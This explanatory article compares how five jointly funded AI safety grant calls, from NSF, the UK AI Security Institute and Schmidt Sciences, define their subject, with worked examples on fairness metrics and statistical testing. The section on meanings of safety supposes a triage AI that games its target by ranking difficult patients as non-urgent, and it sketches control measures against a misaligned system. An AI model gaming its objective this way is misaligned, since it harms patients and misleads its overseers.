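# How jointly funded grant calls define AI safety

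## What a jointly funded call is and how it defines its subject

A call for proposals is a public document in which a funder invites researchers to compete for money and sets the rules for judging their proposals. American agencies often call it a "solicitation". Governments, charities and companies issue calls for research on AI safety, which in the broadest sense is work on keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. Sometimes they fund a call jointly. One body, the host, then issues the call and runs the competition, while the others, the co-funders, contribute money, computing or staff time.

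AI safety has no standard definition, so whoever drafts a jointly funded call has to decide what it covers. Staff at Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy that has both hosted and co-funded calls, wrote in its draft research agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), that "AI safety" is "not a well-defined term". Hosts have defined the term differently, and their definitions determine which researchers get funded.

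### From draft to award

Funders usually draft a joint call from existing texts. When the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency for basic research, joined Amazon in inviting proposals on fairness in 2021, it revised an earlier call. NSF staff cited a forum of scientific academies, a workshop on fairness in machine learning and the federal plan for AI research as background. Schmidt Sciences and four partners drew inspiration for their 2026 call on interacting AI agents from three papers, each published by one of the partners, as they explain in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

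An NSF solicitation can set its own format rules and review criteria, so a host can build its idea of the subject into the application. Ordinary programme announcements follow generic rules on eligibility and format, according to NSF's *Chapter I*, part of the agency's guide for applicants. NSF explained in 2004 guidance that solicitations are also more focused and run for a limited time with fixed due dates.

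Staff first check that a proposal is complete, on time and in the right format, according to NSF's slides for applicants (2019). *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call NSF ran with two philanthropies, describes the later steps. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on the staff, usually sends the proposal to three to ten outside experts. The officer weighs their advice and recommends to a division director whether to fund the proposal. NSF tries to deliver the director's decision within six months. A grants officer then checks the finances, and only that officer can commit the agency's money.

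NSF has since relaxed the middle step. Under a December 2025 policy, two outside reviews are enough, and in rare cases a staff member's review may replace one of them (University of Utah, *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*). Monmouth University tells its researchers that it expects fit with the programme to count for more as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds research on them, selected proposals for its 2025 fund in two stages. Under the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent a short outline. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks revising it with a "research sponsor" before an independent panel read the full version. The institute's understanding of the subject could therefore shape a proposal even after the call had closed.

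### What paying together means

Joint funding takes several forms, which give co-funders different roles in selecting and overseeing projects. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the two philanthropies behind the 2023 call, gave their share to NSF. They could observe the review and read unattributed reviews, but NSF made the decisions, and no employee of either organisation could take part in a proposal. NSF did not let Amazon observe the review. However, each winning team was to receive separate awards from NSF and Amazon, and Amazon could ask for its own reports and meetings.

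The Alignment Project, the British institute's 2025 fund, is looser and lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. Some funders accept companies as applicants, and a company may receive investment in return for shares, where a university would receive a grant, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Funders can also divide the winning projects among themselves. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR, for example, paid for two projects at the Alberta institute Amii (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Applications had closed five months earlier, so the two companies' money cannot have affected the wording of the call.

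The most marginal case of joint funding is a 2024 British scheme on risks to society, hosted by the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). According to the institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the peer review and award process, while the institute made the final choice. EPSRC and Innovate UK count as co-funders because they contributed staff time.

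### Six places where a host defines the subject

The title and opening paragraph of a call are a poor guide to what it will pay for. A host defines the subject in six places. Suppose a government agency and a health charity issue a call on AI in emergency departments. These invented sentences could all stand in it:

1. Stated aim: "We fund research that makes AI safe to use in emergency care."
2. Topic list: "Topics include, but are not limited to, explaining urgency scores, detecting faulty sensor data and studying how nurses use the scores."
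3. Exclusions: "We do not fund work whose only result is a more accurate score."
4. Required sections: "Each proposal must contain a section headed Failure Test, with a numerical limit on missed emergencies and a plan for checking it."
5. Review criteria: "Reviewers will ask whether the evidence would convince a hospital regulator."
6. Who may lead: "The lead investigator must bring expertise in computer science."

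Almost anyone who studies hospitals could apply under the first sentence alone, but by the end of the sixth, only computer scientists who can measure a failure rate could.

In the real calls, the topic list is usually the least restrictive of the six. Schmidt Sciences and its partners describe their research questions as "guidance, not an exhaustive specification", and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* is open to projects outside the listed problems if they address one of two central questions. Exclusions are stricter, and Schmidt Sciences and its partners name ten kinds of work that they would not fund. Review criteria can add a non-technical condition. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers consider whether commercial interests would be unlikely to solve the problem anyway, so a problem that companies will fix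 for profit is a poor candidate, however dangerous it is. Leadership rules limit who can lead a project by discipline and employer. Under the 2021 fairness call, for example, a sociologist without computing expertise could join a project but not lead one.

Required sections need the closest reading, because they work by the opposite logic to a topic list. A proposal has to match only one topic, or something like it if the list is open, but it has to contain every required section. Let T₁ to Tₙ be the sets of projects that fit each listed topic, O the other projects that an open list lets in, and R₁ to Rₖ the sets of projects that have something real to put in each required section. Leaving the other four places aside, the call admits

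(T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ ∪ O) ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ.

Adding a topic can widen this set but never narrow it, and the reverse is true of adding a required section. In the invented call, an anthropologist who wants to watch nurses overrule the urgency score matches the third topic exactly but has nothing to write under "Failure Test". A real example is the 2021 fairness call. NSF listed proofs that certain fairness criteria contradict one another among the contributions it wanted, but it also required every proposal to include a section on building, piloting or deploying the work in real systems. A mathematician who has a proof but no system would struggle to write that section.

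In both of its calls, NSF warned that it would return a proposal without review if a required section was missing, so no outside expert would read it. *Chapter II*, the part of NSF's guide on preparing proposals, says NSF will strictly enforce its format rules in general. A complete proposal on the wrong subject may fare better, since the programme officer usually tries to move it to a more suitable programme, according to the NSF slides.

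The contrast is not absolute. Monmouth University warns that NSF can also return a proposal unread for not responding to the call. An applicant can get past the staff check by writing a few thin paragraphs under the right heading, but in both NSF calls the required headings are also review criteria, so the experts will mark the thin section down. Not every host requires such headings. The Alignment Project's outline form asks for ordinary things such as a problem, deliverables and a budget, so the call relies more on its scope questions and criteria to define its subject.

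### One hospital, several meanings of safety

An AI system in an emergency department might read each new patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure and rank waiting patients by urgency, a task called triage. Researchers who all want this system to be safe could ask quite different questions about it.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. Here it might mean treating older and younger patients equally, but there are several ways to measure equality. Suppose 40 of 100 older patients and 20 of 100 younger ones need help at once. A perfectly accurate system marks 40 and 20 as urgent, so it fails statistical parity, which requires the same share of urgent marks in each group. A system that marks 30 in each group passes, but it misses at least ten emergencies among the older patients and raises at least ten false alarms among the younger.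 NSF acknowledged in 2021 that different metrics can lead to different conclusions and that choosing between them is not only a technological matter. The larger aim of that call is trustworthiness, an umbrella term for qualities said to justify relying on a system, including fairness, transparency, reliability and accountability.

Robustness means that a system keeps behaving correctly under unusual, shifted or extreme conditions. The ranking should stay correct in a heatwave, after the hospital buys new monitors, or when a coach crash brings in thirty people at once. Good average results on last year's records do not show that it will. One of the failures NSF singled out in 2023 is silent failure, which here would mean that the system reports high confidence about patients unlike any in its training data.

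Assurance is evidence, by proof or testing, that a system meets a stated safety requirement under stated conditions. A system can be robust for years without anyone having such evidence. Suppose the hospital requires that the system miss fewer than one heart attack in 1,000. A system that misses exactly one in 1,000 has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of detecting *n* in a row, which falls below 5 per cent at about 3,000. The testers therefore need about 3,000 heart attacks in a row without a miss to claim 95 per cent confidence, and the claim covers only patients like those in the test.

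Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If the hospital trained the system to shorten the average wait of urgent patients, the system could do so by ranking slow, difficult cases as non-urgent, which would remove their waits from the average. It might do this reliably, in every season and for every group, and still pursue the wrong goal. The AI Security Institute describes alignment as developing systems that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. The 2023 call partly covers alignment too, because NSF included systems that competently pursue unintended objectives among the failures it wanted researchers to prevent.

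Control means keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is not aligned. A control researcher assumes that the ranking may be working against the hospital and looks for limits that hold anyway. For instance, a nurse might have to confirm every downgrade, and a separate program might audit a random sample of cases. The AI Security Institute's research agenda separates control and alignment into two central questions, one about stopping dangerous actions that a system may attempt and one about designing systems that do not attempt them. The hospital example does not fit perfectly here, because the institute has in mind future systems far more powerful than a ranking tool, which hardly attempts anything. A later version that orders tests, moves staff and negotiates with other hospitals would be a better fit.

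That later version introduces two more meanings. Systemic AI safety means protecting the institutions and infrastructure into which AI is deployed, as distinct from changing the model. It covers questions such as whether nurses can still do triage by hand if the system goes down across a whole region, and who is responsible for the system's mistakes. The AI Safety Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) includes one such project, on who makes the decisions and owns the risks when healthcare adopts AI. Multi-agent safety means preventing harms that arise when many AI agents run by different parties interact. For example, the agents of the hospital, the ambulance service and a neighbouring hospital might each serve their owner well by passing on costly patients, and a sick person could then spend the night in transit. A researcher who examined only one of the three agents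 might find nothing wrong.

### The five calls

The table lists the five calls by date. The systemic grants opened on 15 October 2024, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* (2024). The multi-agent call opened on 11 June 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The Alignment Project has run one round, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

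| Call | Years | Host | Co-funders | Definition in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in Artificial Intelligence | 2021, revising an earlier call | NSF | Amazon | AI that treats groups fairly and so deserves their trust |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–2024 | NSF | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Systems that stay safe in unforeseen conditions, with rigorous evidence that they do |
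| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | EPSRC, Innovate UK | Protection of society and its infrastructure from risks of AI deployment |
| The Alignment Project | 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | At opening: Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Added later: OpenAI, Microsoft, CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Advanced AI that does what people intend, or that people can stop from doing harm |
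| Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World | 2026 | Schmidt Sciences | Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, ARIA, Google.org | Prevention of harms from many agents that different parties deploy |

All five calls were public competitions with contributions from more than one body and rules that anyone can read. They vary widely in how they define their subject and in the type of co-funder. NSF hosted two of them and the British institute another two, so readers can compare how each host worked with different partners. These criteria exclude funders who act alone, as Schmidt Sciences does in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). The fairness call is the loosest fit, since NSF and Amazon presented its subject as fairness and trustworthiness and did not label it AI safety. But excluding it would assume that discrimination by a machine is not a safety problem, which is one of the points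 in dispute.

The five calls were chosen for variety, so they cannot show how common each definition is. Five is also too few for any statistical claim about causes. If two calls shared a definition and were the only two with company money, that match would still occur one time in ten if the money had been assigned at random, because there are ten ways to pick two calls out of five. No other two-way split of five cases gives a stronger result, and the usual threshold in statistics is one in twenty. Five calls can still refute a sweeping claim, such as that the co-funder always sets the definition, because one clear counterexample is enough.

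## Safety as fairness and trustworthiness: the National Science Foundation and Amazon

The Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence grew out of a conversation between NSF and Amazon, according to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. In March 2019 the two organizations announced that each would commit up to $10 million over three years. Natarajan (2019), a vice president in the Amazon group that develops the voice assistant Alexa, wrote that the company was taking part because it considered fair machine learning systems critical to keeping its customers' trust. NSF issued calls in 2019, 2020 and 2021 and made 34 awards.

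### From fairness to acceptance

NSF and Amazon reasoned that AI can bring growth and better health only if people accept it on a large scale, and that people will accept it only if it is trustworthy. NSF wrote in 2021 that trustworthiness depends on the ability to "assess and demonstrate" that a system is fair, transparent, explainable and accountable. For example, even if a bank's loan model treats every applicant impartially, an applicant who can't find out how it works has little reason to believe that it does.

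NSF deliberately chose fairness over broader themes such as trustworthiness or "human-centered design", according to *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings. Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, divided the subject into four kinds of problem. One is that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict. Another is working out how a system reached a result, which counts as fairness because people can challenge a decision once they have an explanation. The other two are using AI to make existing institutions fairer and removing bias from AI itself.

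There were good practical reasons to start with fairness. Courts and employers were already using algorithms to judge people, so researchers could find a harm worth studying without speculating about future machines. They could also measure it, using statistics that NSF traced back to educational testing and occupational assessment.

The argument is weakest on acceptance. People can reject a fair system, or accept an unfair one because they do not know it is unfair. NSF nevertheless wanted methods that would "ensure acceptance" as well as trustworthiness and a lack of bias, as if acceptance followed from the other two.

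### What the 2021 call asked for

The topic list in 2021 was broad. It ran from designing fairness into systems to "ethical decision-support", and NSF welcomed every area of application, including logistics and education. The examples of technical contributions were more specific:

- algorithms that adjust when a population subgroup differs between the training data and the test data
- proofs that certain fairness criteria are inconsistent with one another
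- device interfaces that make a system's results easier for people to interpret
- design choices that affect fairness in speech, vision and language systems
- statistical methods for detecting bias while a system is running.

Each project also had to be clearly driven by fairness and "show computational innovation". An algorithm that helped a minority group only incidentally would fail the first condition, and a historical study of discrimination in mortgage lending would fail the second. NSF named sociology and economics among the relevant fields, but it required the lead investigator to bring computing expertise, which left those fields in a supporting role.

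NSF also told applicants that proposals centred on differential privacy would suit its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme better. This technique adds carefully measured random noise to results computed from personal data, so that an observer can learn very little about whether any one person's record is in the data. Privacy is arguably part of trustworthiness, so the boundary probably reflects how NSF divides work among its programmes as much as any theory of what makes AI trustworthy.

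### What changed between the calls

The central argument hardly changed between the 2019 and 2021 calls, but several of the terms around it did.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected awards | 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 |
| Size of each award | $750,000 to $1.25 million | $600,000 to $1 million |
| Expected total | $7.6 million | $7.6 million |
| Computer science expertise of lead investigator | "expected" | "must" |
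| Social and behavioural fields named | Psychology, cognitive science | Also sociology, decision science, economics |
| Conflict between fairness measures | One example of theoretical work | Also a passage on how to choose a measure |
| Additional topics | – | Participatory design, fairness objectives, algorithmic advances, broad accessibility and utility |

NSF thus broadened the social side of the subject while tightening the rule on who could lead. Its revision note listed only the budget range as a significant change since 2020, which suggests that much of the new wording dates from the 2020 call. However, sociology, decision science and economics were probably added to the list of disciplines in 2021. The Association for Psychological Science's *NSF Funding Opportunity on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about the 2020 call, quotes a version of the list that ends with psychology.

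### Why fairness measures conflict

The inconsistency that NSF invited researchers to study follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a court uses an algorithm to flag defendants as likely to reoffend if released on bail, and judges keep everyone it flags in jail. Four quantities describe how the algorithm performs on a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who would reoffend if released.
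- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who would reoffend whom the algorithm fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who would not reoffend whom it flags anyway.

Correct flags cover a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group with a wrong flag, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who would not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

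FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this identity in 2017. It means that if two groups have different base rates, an imperfect algorithm with the same PPV and FNR in both must have different false positive rates. For example, an algorithm might have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

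| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Of these, missed | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

This algorithm is fair by one measure and unfair by another. A judge can point out that its flags are right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, while a defendant in group A can object that people in that group who would not reoffend are four times as likely to go to jail as people in group B who would not reoffend.

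Equalising the false positive rates means giving up something else. The algorithm could lower group A's rate to 0.05 with the same PPV only by missing 400 of the 500 people who would reoffend. Raising group B's rate to 0.20 with the same FNR would mean flagging 120 more people who would not reoffend, which would reduce the PPV in group B to 0.5 without helping anyone in group A. More accurate prediction narrows the gap, but the gap closes completely only if the base rates are equal or nobody is wrongly flagged.

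One funded project asked members of the public which measure of fairness they preferred for bail decisions. Brookings reports that respondents slightly favoured equal false positive rates over equal accuracy. COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm notorious for its use in American courts, was equally accurate overall for Black and white defendants but produced more false positives for Black defendants.

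A survey of which error people mind more can't show that the base rates are sound. Courts do not observe reoffending directly, so they rely on police and court records. *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019) describes research on predictive policing at the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded. The research found that at least nine jurisdictions had used or developed such tools with data from periods of corrupt, racially biased or unlawful policing. If the bail records have similar problems, part of the difference between the base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 reflects police conduct rather than reoffending.

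NSF wanted policy makers, business leaders, product developers and the justice system, among others, to inform the choice of measure, and described them as taking part in implementing and evaluating a system. Defendants are not on the list, although the 2021 call's topics included participatory design, in which the people a system affects help design it.

### What the programme paid for

NSF made 10 awards in the first round, 11 in the second (NSF, 2021) and 13 in the third. The third round was worth up to $9.5 million (NSF, 2022), a quarter more than the call had planned. The first-round projects included work on racial disparities in health care and on the fair distribution of food to people in need.

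Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* describes the third-round projects. A University of Illinois team set out to change what counts as a working speech recogniser. Recognisers often do worse for people with regional accents, second-language accents or disabilities. The team planned one set of tests to show which groups a product fails and another to find the speech sounds it gets wrong. It also planned training methods to make a recogniser work equally well for every group in the data.

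Researchers at Bowling Green State University worked on the scores that American juvenile courts use to predict whether a young person will offend again. They planned to generate explanations of the scores automatically and test whether young people and court staff understood the explanations. They also planned to check whether the scores worked equally well for different groups, such as boys and girls.

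Investigators at Harvard questioned the usual definition of fairness, observing that statistical fairness criteria can reduce the welfare of the groups they are meant to protect. They proposed to start from people's own preferences, as economists do. The work was abstract, but the team tied it to a system that informs decisions on where to resettle refugees. A Michigan State University project likewise applied a theory of the trade-off between fairness and usefulness to face recognition. Theorists could evidently meet NSF's demand for real systems by finding a suitable application.

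Duke University's project interpreted the subject most broadly, and a call on medical safety could have funded the same work. Its researchers wanted to help doctors treat critically ill patients at risk of seizures that can damage the brain. They planned to estimate the effect of treatment by matching each treated patient with similar untreated ones, and to present the resulting advice as short decision trees that a doctor can check. In its published summary, the team stressed interpretability and trust and did not mention discrimination.

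The published sums understate the size of some projects. Amazon Science lists several at about $393,000, well under the call's minimum of $600,000, probably because the figures leave out Amazon's share. The award budgets on NSF's own site omit that share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

The 2021 call was the last. Todd Leen, one of the programme's directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away" and that its general computing directorate would absorb the work. Brookings warned that fairness research might then lose its own budget line and its consolidated reporting.

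### The 2019 dispute over Amazon's part

Amazon was an awkward partner for research on fairness. MIT researchers had found that its image-analysis service, Rekognition, could not reliably tell the sex of people with darker skin in some scenarios, a finding Amazon disputed. The American Civil Liberties Union had also reported that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. VentureBeat mentioned both findings in the week of the announcement and interviewed Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington, who argued that Amazon was piggybacking on NSF's respected peer review. Weber said that if Amazon wanted to help, it should just give NSF the money. Packt Hub's *Amazon joins NSF in funding research exploring fairness in AI* also quoted his complaint that Amazon could "put its logo on a national solicitation" for a paltry sum.

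Other critics worried that Amazon would influence the research. Whittaker wrote on Twitter that Amazon would review applications and advise grantees, and Patrick Shafto asked what NSF gained by letting the company "put their thumb on this topic". Packt Hub collected their posts. But NSF barred Amazon from reviewing applications, and the company could advise grantees only if they agreed.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, made the broadest case, in *Nature*. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* reported that Benkler grouped the programme with Facebook's funding of an AI ethics centre in Munich and Google's short-lived ethics board. He wanted governments to fund organisations that work on fair AI and to make companies share data with independent researchers. In December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame listed the programme in *The Intercept* among a series of corporate efforts to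 steer the debate towards "bias" and "fairness".

In a reply to Benkler sent to AIwire, NSF argued that partnerships with industry bring pressing real-world problems to university researchers, and that many other agencies and companies had also made fairness a priority and stood to benefit. It said that Amazon would not select proposals, that Amazon researchers would advise only if an awardee wanted them to, and that the programme would produce open-source tools, public datasets and publications.

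This is a good answer to the charge that Amazon would pick the winners. None of the grantees Brookings later contacted had concerns about selection, though NSF and Amazon both donate to Brookings. The answer is weak against Shafto's objection, because whoever chooses the subject shapes the research before anyone submits a proposal.

The evidence on who chose fairness is mixed. NSF was interested in the area before the programme began. According to Brookings, it had funded 21 exploratory grants on AI and society from 2018. Its computing directorate also invited proposals on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in a separate letter. But NSF has described the programme as the product of talks with Amazon, and Natarajan announced it in sentences that match the call almost word for word. The match shows that NSF and Amazon agreed on the text, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

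The awards do not seem to have been chosen to protect Amazon. One project, at Columbia University, dealt with discrimination in online advertising auctions, pricing and marketing, all close to Amazon's own business. Another planned to let the public pool their experiences of an AI system, for instance through a browser extension, to expose bias that no single user could detect. But Amazon did benefit from some of the terms. NSF required permissive licences for the code, which let a company build it into closed products, and Amazon was to receive a royalty-free licence to any inventions. NSF tightened other terms after the dispute. In 2019 Amazon could supply awardees with prototypes, but in 2021 it could only refer them to software that was already public.

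Another objection is that fairness research can achieve only so much, whoever pays for it. Whittaker told Congress in June 2019 that even perfectly accurate face recognition would raise questions of justice if the authorities used it to track vulnerable people. Her best example was a risk algorithm at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which recommended whether to detain or release immigrants. In 2017 the agency changed it so that it could only recommend detention. Such an algorithm has a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0 in every group, so it passes any test of equal error rates. NSF requires computational innovation, which favours projects that improve an algorithm over projects that study whether an agency should have it.

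### Whether this is a definition of safety

The 2021 call presents safety as one of the benefits of AI, alongside economic growth and health, rather than as the purpose of the research, so NSF and Amazon did not define AI safety as fairness. They defined a subject for research, which can be compared with the subjects of the later calls because each is an answer to the question of which harms from AI are worth paying to prevent. They did not reject other answers. The call does not mention systems that escape human control, but NSF had other programmes, so this omission is weak evidence of what the agency thought dangerous.

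Some of the work would have fitted a safety call with little change. Unnecessary jailing is a serious harm. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas won an award to study how models can adjust to data that differ from their training data, which is also a robustness problem. According to Amazon Science, the team's example was loan models that became inaccurate when the pandemic changed people's incomes.

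The main difficulty with defining safety as fairness is that fairness compares groups, while safety usually requires a minimum standard. The bail algorithm has the same false negative rate, 0.2, in both groups. An emergency department's triage system with that rate for both older and younger patients would miss one emergency in five, so it would be unsafe despite treating the groups equally. If the rates differed, the department could equalise them by making the system worse for the group it served better. Researchers can add a minimum standard of their own, as the Illinois team did when it decided that a speech recogniser works well only if it works well for all its users.

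## Safety as robustness and assurance: the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Unlike the fairness call, NSF's 2023 call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, asked for a precise minimum standard that the whole system must meet. A learning-enabled system, such as a driverless car that recognises objects with a neural network, contains machine learning components. Each team had to state what its system must do to count as safe, under which conditions, and what rigorous evidence would show that the system does this.

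NSF published the call in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures and planned to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million of this and classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Federal News Network described the aim more traditionally, as applying safety principles learned from bridge and airplane construction to software. NSF's Michael Littman told the network that software should remain safe even as it adapts to new data.

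### What a proposal had to contain

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its accuracy on a fixed set of test cases. NSF argued that such a score gives only limited assurance about how the model will behave in unprecedented conditions, but conceded that verifying a learned component for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". As a compromise, it wanted teams to test systems on data generated systematically from environments that are realistic "yet appropriately pessimistic", and to monitor the systems for surprises after deployment.

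The safety requirement had to be end-to-end, meaning that it covers the behaviour of the whole system. In an invented project on a driverless campus shuttle, for example, a neural network spots pedestrians and an ordinary controller applies the brakes. An end-to-end requirement would be that the shuttle stops in time. The shuttle could meet this requirement even if the network missed a pedestrian in one video frame and found her in the next. It could also fail the requirement even if the network found every pedestrian, because it might find them too late for the brakes to help.

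NSF listed six things that every proposal must do and sorted them under four required headings. The table's last column shows how the shuttle team might respond.

| Required section | What the proposal must do | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Discuss the learned components and say why they suit the system | A neural network, because nobody can write rules for recognising every pedestrian |
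| Rationale | State in plain English what end-to-end safety means, on a mathematical or empirical basis | "The shuttle fails to stop in time in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings" |
| Rationale | Justify why this property is critical | A collision could kill someone |
| Safety Plan | Identify the environmental assumptions under which the property holds | Daylight, speeds below 20 km/h, pedestrians visible from 15 metres |
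| Safety Plan | Provide an automated, semi-automated or interactive technique for establishing how far the system has the property | Software that generates crossings in a simulator and counts the failures |
| Validation | Check the technique through rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with an actual system, which may be a scaled-down one | A comparison of the simulator's results with those of a small shuttle on a closed track |

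For the final task, NSF wanted teams to validate the technique for testing the shuttle as well as the shuttle itself, because a simulator full of unusually careful pedestrians would give even a dangerous shuttle a good safety score.

This definition is useful because an outsider can tell whether a team has failed by checking whether the shuttle meets its limit under the stated conditions, whereas the meaning of "trustworthy" is open to argument. But a precise requirement can still be a bad one. For example, a shuttle could meet a requirement to avoid hitting pedestrians by staying parked. Alur and colleagues' *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a meeting between the programme's grantees and other safety researchers, mentions a common remedy, the "reach-avoid" requirement. Here, the shuttle would have to reach the library and avoid pedestrians on the way.

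NSF offered up to $800,000 over three years for "Foundation" projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for "Synergy" projects, which had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. It expected to make up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each deadline. At their maximum size, these nine awards would total the $10 million available each year.

### How much evidence a requirement takes

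The shuttle's limit is the same as the one for heart attacks in the triage example, so the team again needs about 3,000 clean tests to claim 95 per cent confidence. More exactly, it needs *n* independent tests, each drawn at random from the stated conditions, with *n* large enough that a shuttle with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

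*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The team therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. The 95 per cent means that this procedure would wrongly pass an inadequate shuttle at most one time in 20, not that this particular shuttle has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

For any small limit *p*, the number of clean tests needed is close to 3/*p*, so stricter limits require many more tests. One failure in 1,000 crossings would be far too high a rate for a real shuttle, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. If one test fails, the team would need about 4,740 tests in total, with no other failures, to support the original claim. Even a shuttle ten times safer than required has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests.

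The 2,995 tests must also be independent, so nearly identical video clips from one sunny afternoon would not be enough, however many the team collected.

Even a perfect run says little about other conditions. Suppose the shuttle fails in 1 of 20,000 crossings in clear weather and 1 of 100 in fog, and that 1 per cent of the tests take place in fog. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00015,

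which is well within the limit, and it has a 64 per cent chance of completing all 2,995 tests without a failure. Then comes a month in which a fifth of the crossings are in fog. The rate is now

0.8 × 0.00005 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002,

or twice the limit, although the shuttle itself has not changed. Only about 30 of the tests were in fog. Thirty clean tests support the claim that the failure rate in fog is below about 10 per cent, and no more than that.

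This is why it helps to state environmental assumptions and test pessimistically. If the team ran 2,995 failure-free tests in fog and another 2,995 in clear weather, its claim would hold for any mixture of the two. It would still not cover snow, and a designer may not think of every condition that matters. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls it a key challenge that designers can struggle to anticipate how novelty will enter a system's operating environment. Retraining the neural network would also void the result, because the team tested the old network.

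Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss, but Alur and colleagues point out that a monitor on the road often has no correct answer to compare with the system's output. They also warn that statistical methods can miss rare events and are brittle when conditions change.

Mathematical proof avoids sampling. A team might prove local robustness, for instance, which means that a network's output stays the same whenever its input changes by less than a fixed amount. Researchers have also checked properties of a family of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft in flight. But proofs also depend on assumptions about the environment, so a proof that small changes to each pixel do no harm may be of little use in fog. The methods also scale poorly. Alur and colleagues add that preparing for exaggerated worst cases can make a system overly cautious and therefore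 less safe. For example, a shuttle that brakes hard for every shadow will eventually injure a passenger.

### What the exclusions rule out

NSF declared four kinds of work out of scope:

- applications of existing machine learning methods that ignore safety characteristics, such as robustness, rare extreme losses, uncertainty and changing conditions of use
- work on learning-enabled systems without a simultaneous focus on their safety
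- work that improves safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy
- research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries.

The first two overlap, and together they make it harder to relabel ordinary machine learning as safety research. The word "simultaneously" in NSF's text also seems to rule out building a system now and leaving its safety to a later grant.

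The third exclusion is more contentious, since a more accurate pedestrian detector may well save lives. The best argument for it is that public money adds more to safety research than to accuracy research. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for accuracy, but safety is hard to turn into revenue and so gets less of their attention, as Alur and colleagues argue in recommending government support for academic safety research. In practice, the line between the two is blurry. When the shuttle's network overlooks a pedestrian, that is both an accuracy error and a hazard. NSF excluded only work that raises safety "primarily" by improving performance on measures unrelated to safety, which left reviewers some room for judgement.

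NSF gave no reason in the call for excluding adversaries. It may have been dividing work among its programmes, as it probably was when it steered differential privacy away from the fairness call. There is also a technical reason to separate the two subjects. Random tests estimate how often a system fails by chance, not whether an attacker could make it fail. If a certain pattern of stickers on a road sign makes the shuttle ignore pedestrians, the pattern might never turn up in 3 million random tests, but anyone who knows it could cause the failure at will.

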